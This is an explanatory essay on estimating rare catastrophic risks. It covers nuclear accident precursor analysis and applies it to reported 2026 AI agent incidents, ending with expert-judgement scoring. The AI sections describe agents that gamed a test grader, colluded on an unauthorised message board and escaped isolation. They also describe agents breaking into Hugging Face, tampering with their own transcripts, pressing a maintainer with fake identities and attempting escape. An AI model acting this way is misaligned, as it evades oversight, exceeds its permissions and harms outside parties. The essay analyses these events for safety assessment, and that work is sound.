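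Critics have also said that uncertainty about an argument could lower the risk as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary probabilities, but when the calculated risk is close to zero, it has almost no room to fall, so practically any doubt raises the total. Another objection is that applying the formula would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be fatal, so the risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper and find that, even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk from their example rises to about one in ten million.

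Sometimes a reference class can supply the missing term, the chance of failure if the argument for safety is unsound. Suppose an official in 1981 had given the Shuttle managers' argument a 90% chance of being sound, and had expected the Shuttle to fail as often as the average rocket, about 7% of the time, if it was unsound. The official's estimate of the total risk would have been about 0.7%, or 1 in 140, with almost none of it coming from the managers' own figure. That is within a factor of about two of the Shuttle's eventual record. No similar reference class exists for igniting the atmosphere or creating strangelets, so the term remains a guess in those cases.

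*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on public risk assessment that compares AI with the Challenger disaster, defends using such guesses. The engineers who warned against launching Challenger had no large statistical trials to draw on either. The paper argues that when a decision can't wait and doing nothing is just one of the options, there is no alternative to rough and contested probabilities from expert judgement. Those probabilities can still be inaccurate, even though this argument justifies using them.

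The paper also notes that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. If an analyst's estimate is 5%, doubts about the argument could move it in either direction, and a correction of one in a million is irrelevant. The formula is more useful for checking a developer's claim that a particular model is almost certainly safe. Suppose the developer puts the risk of severe harm at 1 in 100,000 because the model cannot evade its monitors. If an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that this argument is wrong, and that the risk would then be 1%, the total risk is about 1 in 1,000.

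The most direct way to lower such a figure is to make the argument less likely to be wrong. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, seeking separate arguments based on different theories, and having a second team challenge the assessors by arguing that the danger is real. They also suggest checking whether the same model correctly predicts smaller, more frequent failures, which people can observe before a catastrophe happens.

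## Precursor analysis in nuclear power

A reactor core melts only after several safeguards have failed, and the early failures happen far more often than the full sequence. Between 1969 and 1979, American commercial reactors had one accident that severely damaged a core and more than 160 precursors, in which only part of such a sequence occurred. Precursor analysis uses these events as data. Analysts take the failures that happened as given and calculate only the chance that the rest would have followed.

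Lewis and colleagues recommended precursor analysis in their 1978 review of the *Reactor Safety Study*. The NRC started its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Sattison (2004) recalls in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* that the accident made the work more urgent because people wanted to know how close other plants had come to damaging a core.

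### From an event report to a probability

The programme depends on plant owners' legal duty to tell the NRC about every failure of a safety function and every departure from their licence conditions. Sattison considers compliance "virtually absolute" because NRC inspectors work permanently at each plant and the penalties for not reporting are severe.

The Idaho National Laboratory, a contractor, first compares each report with a checklist. Its reviewers keep reports of lost grid power, shutdowns with complications, failures of emergency cooling, and anything else that in their experience could have led to core damage. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), they discard about 85% of the reports at this stage.

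When an event needs detailed analysis, an NRC analyst enters what happened into the plant's risk model. The analyst sets the failure probability to 1 for equipment that failed and keeps the usual probability for equipment that worked, because it might have failed on another day. The model then calculates the conditional core damage probability (CCDP), the probability that the event would have ended in core damage.

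In February 1983, for example, the automatic shutdown system at the Salem 1 reactor failed twice within three days, because the same mechanical fault had jammed both its breakers. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds after the first failure. The NRC gives the event a CCDP of 5 × 10^−3. An event can have a CCDP above zero even if every safeguard works. When South Texas 1 lost grid power in July 2024, its emergency generators and pumps started, but the CCDP was still 4 × 10^−6.

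The earlier example of a plant with two backup generators shows how the arithmetic works. Suppose the grid fails and one generator does not start. Because a tenth of generator failures disable both, the chance that the other one also fails is then about 14% instead of the usual 5%. Crews restore power too late on one occasion in five, so

CCDP = 0.14 × 0.2 ≈ 0.028

Often nothing has gone wrong yet except that a test finds a broken component. The analyst then calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. If one generator has been broken for a month, the grid would also have had to fail in that month. With grid failures once in ten years, and a 0.0014 chance of core damage after a grid failure at a plant with no known faults, the increase is

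(0.1 / 12) × (0.028 − 0.0014) ≈ 2.2 × 10^−4

Overlapping faults matter a great deal. If the second generator was out for maintenance during five days of that month, those five days add about 2.7 × 10^−4, more than the other twenty-five days combined. NRC analysts therefore search a plant's other reports for overlaps, going back at most a year. They can miss some, because owners usually do not have to report the failure of one component when a duplicate was available.

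An event counts as a precursor if its conditional core damage probability (CCDP), or the increase in core damage probability it causes, is at least 10^−6. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls a precursor important at 10^−4 or above and significant at 10^−3 or above, and reports significant precursors to Congress. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Results, Trends, and Insights* (Hunter and Marksberry, 2004) gives the NRC's target as at most one significant precursor a year, changing to zero from 2005.

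For events that shut a reactor down, the NRC raises the lower threshold at some plants to exclude routine shutdowns. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in March 2024 had a CCDP of 6 × 10^−6, higher than the South Texas event's, but it did not count as a precursor because Waterford's threshold was 1.8 × 10^−5.

### Adding up the events

To estimate how often a whole fleet of reactors would damage a core, analysts can add up the conditional probabilities and divide by the exposure:

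core damage frequency ≈ (sum of conditional probabilities) / (reactor-years)

Suppose reactors run for 100 reactor-years without a meltdown and have three precursors, with conditional core damage probabilities of 10^−3, 10^−4 and 10^−5. These add up to 1.11 × 10^−3. Dividing by 100 gives an estimated core damage frequency of about 1.1 × 10^−5 per reactor-year, or once in 90,000 reactor-years. The rule of three, applied to the same 100 reactor-years, gives only an upper bound of 3% per reactor-year.

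Nine tenths of the estimate comes from one event. If the analyst has put that event's CCDP too low by a factor of ten, the true total is about nine times the estimate. The same error in the smallest event's CCDP would put the true total 8% above the estimate.

The sum can also count the same risk twice. For example, a plant that loses grid power once in ten years and has a single backup generator, which is out of order 5% of the time, should lose all power once in 200 years. Over those 200 years the grid fails 20 times, each time with a 5% chance that the generator is broken, and these chances add up to the correct total of one complete loss of power. But the generator is also out of order for ten years in total, during which the grid should fail about once. An analyst who also counts the generator outages gets nearly two complete losses of power instead of one.

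Longer sequences create more opportunities for double counting. According to the programme's first report, overcounting might have made its own estimate up to three times too high. The NRC's research director wrote in a memo on the programme that another NRC office thought the factor could be considerably larger (Minogue 1983, *Interim Research Information Letter 136 Accident Sequence Precursor Program*).

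The method also relies on the same event trees as PRA for the steps of an accident sequence that did not occur. Minogue pointed out that estimates become less reliable further along the tree, because they depend more on calculation and less on observation. The core damage frequency, the programme's best-known result, is at the far end and so is its least reliable. Precursors are therefore a good check on how often the early safeguards fail, but a poor check on the last ones. If analysts are too optimistic about the last safeguards, a PRA and a precursor estimate will both be too low.

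### The first report and the industry's reply

Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, went through about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979. They examined 529 in detail and identified 169 precursors, of which 52 were significant. Few plants had their own risk models, so the analysts used general event trees for most events and estimated many of the failure probabilities from the same reports.

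The precursor study estimated the rate of severe core damage in American reactors at 1.7 × 10^−3 to 4.5 × 10^−3 per reactor-year, or once in 220 to 590 reactor-years. The *Reactor Safety Study* had predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, so the new estimate was 34 to 90 times as high. Part of the gap exists because severe damage is a broader category than a full melt. Duke Power, a plant owner, estimated that this difference in definition accounted for about a factor of ten.

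Three events supplied most of the total. Three Mile Island counted as 1, since the damage had occurred. At Browns Ferry in 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks started a fire that disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling, and workers improvised with other pumps. Minarick and Kukielka gave this event a CCDP of 0.39. At Rancho Seco in 1978, a fault in the power supply to some instruments stopped the normal flow of water to the steam generators. Other readings falsely showed that there was enough water, so the operators were slow to add more, and the steam generators boiled dry. Minarick and Kukielka gave that event a CCDP of 0.25.

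The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry had set up after Three Mile Island, replied that the estimate was too high by a factor of thirty. Its reviewers argued that the event trees left out useful equipment, that some of the failures were irrelevant or easy to repair, and that operators deserved more credit for improvising. They also allowed for improvements that owners had made since the accidents. The NRC compared the two sets of figures:

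| | First report | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | 1 | 0.27 |
| Browns Ferry fire | 0.39 | 0.0036 |
| Rancho Seco | 0.25 | 0.00036 |
| Core damage frequency, all events | 4.5 × 10^−3 | 7.6 × 10^−4 |
| Core damage frequency without these three | 5 × 10^−4 | 1.2 × 10^−4 |

Minogue concluded that INPO had apparently reached its factor of thirty by leaving Three Mile Island out of the comparison. On a like-for-like basis, the two estimates differed by a factor of four to seven. INPO had also reduced the weight of Three Mile Island by spreading it over about 1,500 reactor-years in several countries, without looking for precursors in the years it added. Even so, INPO's total was about 15 times the prediction of the *Reactor Safety Study*.

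The estimates for individual events cast more doubt on the method. Two groups of specialists assessed the same incident at Rancho Seco with the same facts available, and their probabilities differed by a factor of about 700. For Browns Ferry, the factor was over 100. Analysts seem to disagree most about events that came close to disaster, where the outcome depended on how people would have improvised, and those events account for most of the sum.

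INPO made an allowance for repairs. Owners usually fix whatever caused a precursor, so an old event overstates a plant's risk once the fault is gone. The NRC answered that the estimate described only 1969 to 1979. This is a fair defence, but it means that the estimate is not a forecast. An analyst cannot simply drop every event whose cause engineers have fixed, because they fix nearly all of them and the estimate would always end up near zero. Repairs also do not always last. In 1985 a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio failed to close properly, eight years after one had stuck open there.

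An average for the whole fleet can also hide large differences between plants. Davis-Besse alone has had seven significant precursors. The latest was in 2002, when inspectors found that leaks had damaged the reactor vessel's lid and also found faults in the emergency cooling.

Later events suggest that the first estimate was far too high as a forecast. If its lower end had applied to all the world's reactors until the end of 2012, there would have been about 26 accidents instead of three. The second report, which covered 1980 and 1981, put the frequency at 1.6 × 10^−4 per reactor-year, according to Sattison. That is close to the worldwide rate of one accident in 5,000 reactor-years, but the match is partly luck, because only eight events in those two years had a CCDP above 10^−3 and the worldwide record includes reactors unlike any in the United States.

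### Events the models do not cover

Analysts can add a precursor to the total only if they have an event tree for it. At Rancho Seco, cold water later cooled the reactor vessel so quickly that the steel might have cracked under pressure. Minogue thought this was arguably a new class of accident, which earlier PRAs had not treated. The programme can therefore reveal gaps in the models when an event fits no existing tree.

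The report for 1990 covered 28 precursors and listed another 53 potentially significant events that were impractical to analyse, some for lack of information. The reports for 1991 and 1992 also listed more such events than precursors. These events add nothing to the sum, however serious they were.

For decades, the NRC's plant models left out whole categories of hazard. The NRC finished adding earthquakes in 2017 and high winds in 2020. In 2024 most of the models still did not include fires inside the plant, although the most serious precursor in the programme's history was the fire at Browns Ferry. When a fault could matter in a fire, analysts assess it separately, partly by qualitative judgement.

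### Fewer and milder precursors

The NRC lists more than 30 significant precursors in the 1970s, 12 in the 1980s, three in the 1990s and one since. The milder events have also become rarer:

| Years | 10^−3 or more | 10^−4 to 10^−3 | 10^−6 to 10^−4 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–1986 | 5 | 28 | 59 | 31 |
| 1987–1991 | 1 | 43 | 107 | 30 |
| 1992–1997 | 2 | 15 | 64 | 14 |
| 2015–2024 | 0 | 2 | 72 | 7 |

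Sattison warns against reading such figures as a trend in risk, because the NRC repeatedly changed its screening rules and models. The NRC also narrowed what owners had to report. Lochbaum (2015), in *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, counts 3,861 event reports in 1981 and 370 in fiscal year 2013. These changes probably explain some of the fall in mild precursors, but they less convincingly explain the near disappearance of significant ones, which owners would have had to report under any of the rules.

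Plant owners filed 165 event reports in 2024, and reviewers screened out 141 of them (Hunter 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). The NRC identified ten precursors, including one for which the owner had filed no report. Nine were between 10^−6 and 10^−5, and the tenth was still under assessment. There were 74 precursors over the ten years to 2024, the fewest in any decade of the programme. Two of them, both losses of grid power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. The NRC released the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* in June 2026.

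Lochbaum, who then worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, called the programme "about as useful as an appendix on a mannequin". He argued that everyone has already identified the necessary repairs by the time the NRC finishes an analysis, and he knew of no case where the result had changed what anyone did. This is a strong objection to using the programme to decide on repairs at one plant, for which the NRC has faster procedures, but a weaker objection to using it for comparisons across plants. Hunter found that 16 precursors in three years involved failures of emergency diesel generators, equal to the highest number on record, a pattern that no single owner would have seen.

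### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977 a false signal at Davis-Besse closed a valve and cut off water to one of the reactor's two steam generators. With less heat leaving the reactor, its pressure rose. A relief valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped. Within six minutes after the operator shut the reactor down, the remaining water had reached its boiling point, while the gauge that operators used to judge the water level rose to its maximum. According to the NRC's *Precursor Description and Data* sheet for the event, about 25 minutes passed before the operator noticed the open relief valve and stopped the leak by closing another valve.

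The operators had meanwhile turned off the emergency pumps, because the gauge suggested that the reactor had too much water. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor, describes the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The event began almost exactly as the accident at Three Mile Island did eighteen months later, in a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. Davis-Besse had been running at less than a tenth of full power, so its core had little heat to remove, whereas Three Mile Island was near full power and its valve stayed open for more than two hours.

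Some of the manufacturer's engineers had recognised the danger. Devanney recounts in *A Little Background* that Joe Kelly sent a memo on 1 November 1977 suggesting that the company warn its customers. The operator training department dismissed it, and one of its staff replied that the operators had done the right thing, since everything had turned out well. Bert Dunn, who led the work on emergency cooling, sent a much stronger memo in February 1978. The company had still not issued new instructions when the accident happened.

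A ranking by CCDP would not have singled out the Davis-Besse event as a warning of Three Mile Island. The NRC gives the event a CCDP of 10^−3, just enough to make it significant, and Minogue listed it below more than 40 other events from 1969 to 1979. PRA could predict the kind of equipment failures that occurred at Three Mile Island, but the models of the time did not account for operators turning off working equipment. A typical event tree had a branch for pumps failing to start, but none for operators stopping pumps that were already running.

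*Understanding Accident Precursors* notes that before the accident, few if any reactor engineers would have believed that operators would miss the signs of an open relief valve or reduce the flow of water to a reactor that was losing it. Yet the operators at Davis-Besse had done both. The event was most useful as evidence that the engineers' assumption about operators was wrong, and an analyst who calculated the CCDP under that assumption would have missed this.

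The programme could still have helped if it had existed in 1977. The NRC later counted the Davis-Besse incident as one of eight significant precursors that year, few enough for a regulator to investigate each one thoroughly. The NRC would then have had its own reason to ask why the operators had turned off the pumps, regardless of what the manufacturer's training department thought.

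## AI incidents and tests read as precursors

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The known damage was limited, but several safeguards had to fail for the break-in to happen. For a similar event at a reactor, an analyst would calculate a conditional core damage probability (CCDP). For AI agents, an analyst can lay out a sequence of events that leads to severe harm, but there is no data for estimating most of the probabilities in it.

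### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can exploit software flaws, with weaker safeguards than its public products. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

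The number of agents that could have joined the board is less certain. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*), but METR wrote in its report that there were tens of thousands. The share that joined would be 12% using Painter's figure, but only 4% if OpenAI had launched 30,000.

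The agents were trying to pass the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. METR found that the agents quickly got the answers by cheating, but wrongly expected the automated grader to check how they had obtained them. The attack grew out of attempts to learn how the grader worked, and it did not improve their scores. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. Others refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

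| Safeguard | Outcome in July |
|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet and from other agents | Failed |
| Access controls on OpenAI's research systems | Failed |
| Hugging Face's access controls | Failed on dozens of servers |
| Monitoring of the agents' written reasoning | Not running on this test |
| Filters and instructions used in public products | Not applied |
| OpenAI's general security monitoring | Raised alerts, but staff let the tests continue until 19 July |
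| Records of what the agents did | Mostly held, with small-scale tampering in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated |
| Separation from customer data and products | Held |

Two of these safeguards were missing because OpenAI had not extended them to all internal tests. It later found that adding the software and instructions from its public products could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though the team would still have had to act on the alert. This claim is weaker evidence about the next incident, because OpenAI used hindsight from this one to improve the monitor it used in its investigation.

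### Warnings that did not stop the tests

*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's disclosures to reconstruct the warnings. On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious network activity, and staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July another alert revealed that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed testing two days later.

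Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI received another alert on 19 July and traced the attack to its own models the next day. It found the last active copy of the research models still running on 29 July, more than nine weeks after the first warning.

Only the last of these four warnings led OpenAI to end the tests. One in four is an unreliable estimate of the chance that staff stop the agents after a warning, because all four warnings come from a single case that ended badly, and a test that staff had stopped after its first warning would probably never have become public. The four responses were also not independent. OpenAI says that the leaders who dealt with the 5 July alert did not understand the significance of the earlier message board.

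There had been other precursors. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access during internal use. The company found out after the model emailed a researcher who was having lunch in a park. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), an unnamed OpenAI employee said that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, had already concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR reached that conclusion without calculating the probability of a disaster.

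The July incident also shows why analysts should be cautious about giving credit for repairs. OpenAI finished rebuilding the compromised service on 8 July, and on the same day agents regained internet access and set up a new message board. Unlike a repaired reactor valve, which may stick again years later, agents can search for a way around a repair.

### The UK institute's incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident later that month. It had given agents a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, ten of which included unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer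 to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

AISI catalogued 19 such actions. Unlike the figures for most AI incidents, these come with a count of exposure:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The zero is weak evidence about the other five models because, by the rule of three, 44 clean runs are compatible with a rate of up to about 7%, higher than the observed rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. The nine Mythos runs are also weaker evidence than nine separate incidents would be, because most of the activity came from one agent, and later agents found and used the accounts and instructions it had left behind.

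AISI's staff stopped all the runs within an hour of their first alert, but the behaviour had begun up to three days earlier. They found no resulting harm. AISI attributes this partly to ordinary caution, such as the maintainer's refusal and a member of the public who opened the suspicious code only in an isolated environment. It adds that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

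Both incidents involved tasks that were impossible or seemed so. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions implied that no permitted solution existed. If apparently impossible tasks are a common initiating event, developers can make such incidents rarer by checking that every task has a solution. But this would not prevent all of them, since some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

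### An event tree from Hugging Face to severe harm

Suppose an analyst applies the nuclear procedure to the July incident. The analyst takes the break-in as given, with a probability of 1, and asks what else would have had to go wrong to cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A short tree has four further branches:

| Branch | Evidence from 2026 | Missing data |
|---|---|---|
| The agents reach a system that could cause severe harm | Hugging Face has over 18 million users but does not run hospitals or power grids | How often critical systems would withstand such agents |
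| They take a seriously damaging action there | They were looking for ways to pass a test, and some refused to take part | How often agents would cause serious damage for the sake of a task |
| Nobody stops them in time | OpenAI took weeks, and AISI took up to three days | How long it takes to detect agents that are hiding their activity |
| Responders cannot limit the damage | Neither incident got this far | Everything |

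The probability of severe harm, given the break-in, is

P(harm | break-in) = P(reach) × P(damage | reach) × P(not stopped | damage) × P(not contained | not stopped)

If an analyst gives every branch a 2% chance, the result is 1.6 × 10^−7. At 50% per branch it is about 6%, nearly 400,000 times as high. The lower result falls below the NRC's threshold for a precursor, while the higher one would place the July incident among the most serious events on record. Nuclear specialists disagreed by a factor of about 700 over Rancho Seco, even though they had failure rates for pumps and valves, and analysts of AI incidents have no comparable data.

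An attack by a person using AI provides some evidence on the first branch. Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos told the Senate subcommittee that an AI system had directed an attacker towards the control network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette added that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks well. Authorised tests of many utilities could provide a failure rate, which can't be estimated from one attack.

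Drills could also provide data for the third branch. A developer could have agents attempt harmless forbidden actions, without warning the staff on duty, and record how long the staff take to stop them. The second branch is harder to measure, because researchers cannot responsibly test agents on a real hospital, and agents may behave differently in a simulation if they recognise that it is one.

The tree is also incomplete. Between 13 and 19 July the agents turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. With such access, an agent might cause severe harm without attacking another company again, for example by disabling the monitoring of later models. The branches may also share causes. If an agent willing to cause damage is also better at hiding, multiplying separately estimated averages would understate the risk.

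The incident is more informative about an assumption made before the tree was drawn. OpenAI had set up the agents as separate trials, as if one agent's success would not affect the others. But the agents shared discoveries and divided up the work, and METR found that they reached some milestones that none could have reached alone. This was a common-cause failure of the safeguards, because hundreds of agents could use a weakness that one had found. The 1977 Davis-Besse event was also most useful for exposing a wrong assumption.

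### Who has to report an incident

AI companies have far more events to examine than reactor owners do, but no comparable duty to report them. Sources told Mills (2026), writing in *Scoop*, that in September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most were not known to have caused harm, and many were not public.

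That total is hard to interpret without knowing how many runs it came from. The companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, and in some of them they deliberately try to make the models misbehave. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where it could not complete the task any other way. At that rate, a million runs would contain 15,000 attempts. The same number of attempts in ordinary use would be much more alarming.

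The public list is much shorter. By November, companies and outside researchers had disclosed at least a dozen further cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI, according to Nguyen and colleagues. For example, OpenAI's agents had put 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website. Researchers who rely on press coverage also miss what it leaves out. The OECD's incident monitor classifies news articles. It labelled its entry *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) a "hazard" because the article described no actual harm, although the entry's AI-generated summary mentions cybersecurity breaches.

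California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to disclose critical safety incidents. As Booth described the laws in July 2026, the duty applies only to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI was therefore not legally required to disclose the Hugging Face attack. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said the version the legislature first passed would have required disclosure, and he blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change.

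Booth's summary leaves out a provision of SB 53, as enacted in 2025, that also covers a model deceiving its developer to undermine monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This could arguably apply to agents that tampered with their own transcripts. But a company would first have to judge the risk of catastrophe, which the event tree cannot estimate. A nuclear rule with a similar threshold would have captured at most a handful of the 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979.

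Members of Congress responded to the attack with two bills, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The "AI Kill Switch Act" would let federal authorities halt AI models, and the other bill is for independent security audits. An audit can find weak defences, but it does not produce a continuous record of failures. The privacy association IAPP thought any AI safety law might have only a remote chance of passing before the November election.

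Investigators also need access to the evidence. METR had six days at OpenAI's offices to examine one incident. The earlier events in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems were outside its remit, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that OpenAI was forthcoming and removed nothing important without acknowledgement. But it admits that, when editing the report, it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, whereas NRC inspectors do not depend on an invitation.

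Two policy researchers quoted by Common Dreams proposed a federal investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which can compel companies to hand over evidence after a plane crash. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents. They could also remove parts of the data and retrain the model to see which parts caused the behaviour. AI investigators could in principle learn more from each event than reactor engineers, who can't rerun an accident with one cause removed.

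### Tests that produce precursors on purpose

Developers can observe the early steps of a dangerous sequence without waiting for accidents by testing a model on one step at a time in a controlled setting, with a known number of attempts. RepliBench, which AISI published in 2025, does this for self-replication. It divides the process into obtaining resources, copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of its developer's control, running the copy on new computers and keeping it running.

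RepliBench has 86 tasks in 20 families. AISI tested five models, and the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine when tested on the hardest version of each. Models could rent computing power from cloud providers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. AISI concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of replicating on its own. Later in 2025, it reported that success on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60%.

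A model that succeeds once in 14 attempts has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. If replication took four independent steps of that difficulty, the model would complete all four about once in 38,000 tries with one attempt at each step, but about once in 13 with ten attempts at each. An assessor therefore needs to know whether a failed attempt would alert anyone, which a test of ability does not measure.

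Testing steps one at a time also misses how they connect. A model might pass every test but lose track of its goal over the whole sequence, or it might fail one step and get help from another agent. Such help was mostly theoretical when AISI designed RepliBench, but the agents in the July incident regularly asked each other for help. Anthropic's 1.5% figure has the same limitation. Across 10,000 independent runs, it would mean about 150 escape attempts, but if agents can communicate, one successful attempt could give the others a way out.

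### The dispute over "rogue" agents

Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, told senators that the recent incidents were "our warning shots" and that "next time, we may not be so lucky". Kokotajlo told the same hearing that the agents knew they were going beyond their task and continued anyway, although they had received some safety training and their scores on behavioural tests had looked reasonable. He fears that if a similar incident happens in a year or two, people may not notice it. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, their written reasoning is becoming harder to interpret, and they are getting better at the hacking skills they would need to hide evidence. OpenAI also called the attack a "warning shot" about a possible loss of control.

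Nguyen, the Princeton researcher Mihir Kshirsagar and their colleagues reject this description. They argue that people at OpenAI chose the agents' goals, loosened the rules for some tests and resumed work after an alert, so the attack was a conventional failure of technical and operational safeguards. Calling the agents "rogue" could help the company avoid liability by replacing an inquiry into its decisions with a debate about machine behaviour. They see no evidence that OpenAI could not have controlled the agents. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit systems for nuclear plants, told Booth that the test environment was never truly sealed, because the agents could connect to a service for downloading software, whereas nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet.

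The second view is the more convincing account of July. OpenAI had several opportunities to stop the tests, had left useful monitoring switched off, and stopped the agents once it decided to. But human responsibility for a failure does not make it less likely to recur. Operators and managers were also responsible for much of what went wrong at Three Mile Island, and reactor owners still had to treat the accident as evidence about the risk at their own plants.

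The two views lead to different forecasts. If weak company practices are the main cause, serious incidents should become rare once developers isolate their tests properly, monitor every run and give someone the authority to stop it. Incidents should continue anyway if growing capability is the main cause, because more capable agents will find gaps that their developers missed. Some people at OpenAI expect later incidents to be less severe, Mills reports, while other executives and researchers doubt that companies can anticipate every route an agent might take. It isn't possible to tell which view is right from the incidents disclosed in the autumn without a record of which safeguards were running at the time and how many similar runs ended without trouble.

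## Structured expert judgement

Analysts who lack failure data often ask experts for probabilities. Rasmussen's team did so informally in the 1970s, and anyone who wanted probabilities for the steps between the Hugging Face break-in and severe harm would have to ask experts today. Experts already supply many of the inputs to AI risk models. Structured expert judgement is a family of procedures for choosing experts, asking them precise questions and combining their answers into a probability distribution that other people can inspect.

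Colson and Cooke (2018) point out in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that experts' judgements are difficult to check, because analysts turn to experts when they have no better data. In the 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed also asking the experts questions from the same field whose answers the analysts knew or would soon learn, and giving the most weight to the experts who did best on them.

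### Scoring the experts

In Cooke's method, which he called the classical model, experts answer questions with known answers, called seed questions. For each one, an expert gives three values: one that they think the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. The lowest and highest values enclose the expert's 90% range.

If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the range, 45% in its lower band, 45% in its upper band and 5% above it. Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions with these results:

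| Where the true answer fell | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Below the range | 0.5 | 3 |
| Lower band | 4.5 | 2 |
| Upper band | 4.5 | 2 |
| Above the range | 0.5 | 3 |

The calibration score measures how surprising this result would be if the expert were well calibrated. With N questions, an observed share s in each band and an expected share p, the test statistic is

2N × Σ s ln(s/p) = 20 × [2 × 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45)] ≈ 15

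For a well-calibrated expert, this statistic roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, because any three of the shares determine the fourth. The probability of a value of 15 or more is about 0.002, which is the expert's calibration score. An analyst would reject the hypothesis that this expert is well calibrated and conclude that the expert's ranges were far too narrow. The approximation is rough for ten questions, but an exact calculation is even less favourable to the expert. A well-calibrated expert would have six or more of ten answers fall outside their ranges only about once in 7,000 attempts.

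An expert whose results were 0, 5, 4 and 1 would score about 0.68. But experts could also score well by giving ranges so wide that they are useless, so Cooke added a second score for informativeness. It compares each answer with a flat distribution over the whole range of plausible values:

information = Σ p ln(p/r)

where r is the share of the plausible range that each band covers. If the plausible range is 0 to 100, an expert who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one who gives 10, 50 and 90 scores only 0.04. The analyst averages this score over all the questions.

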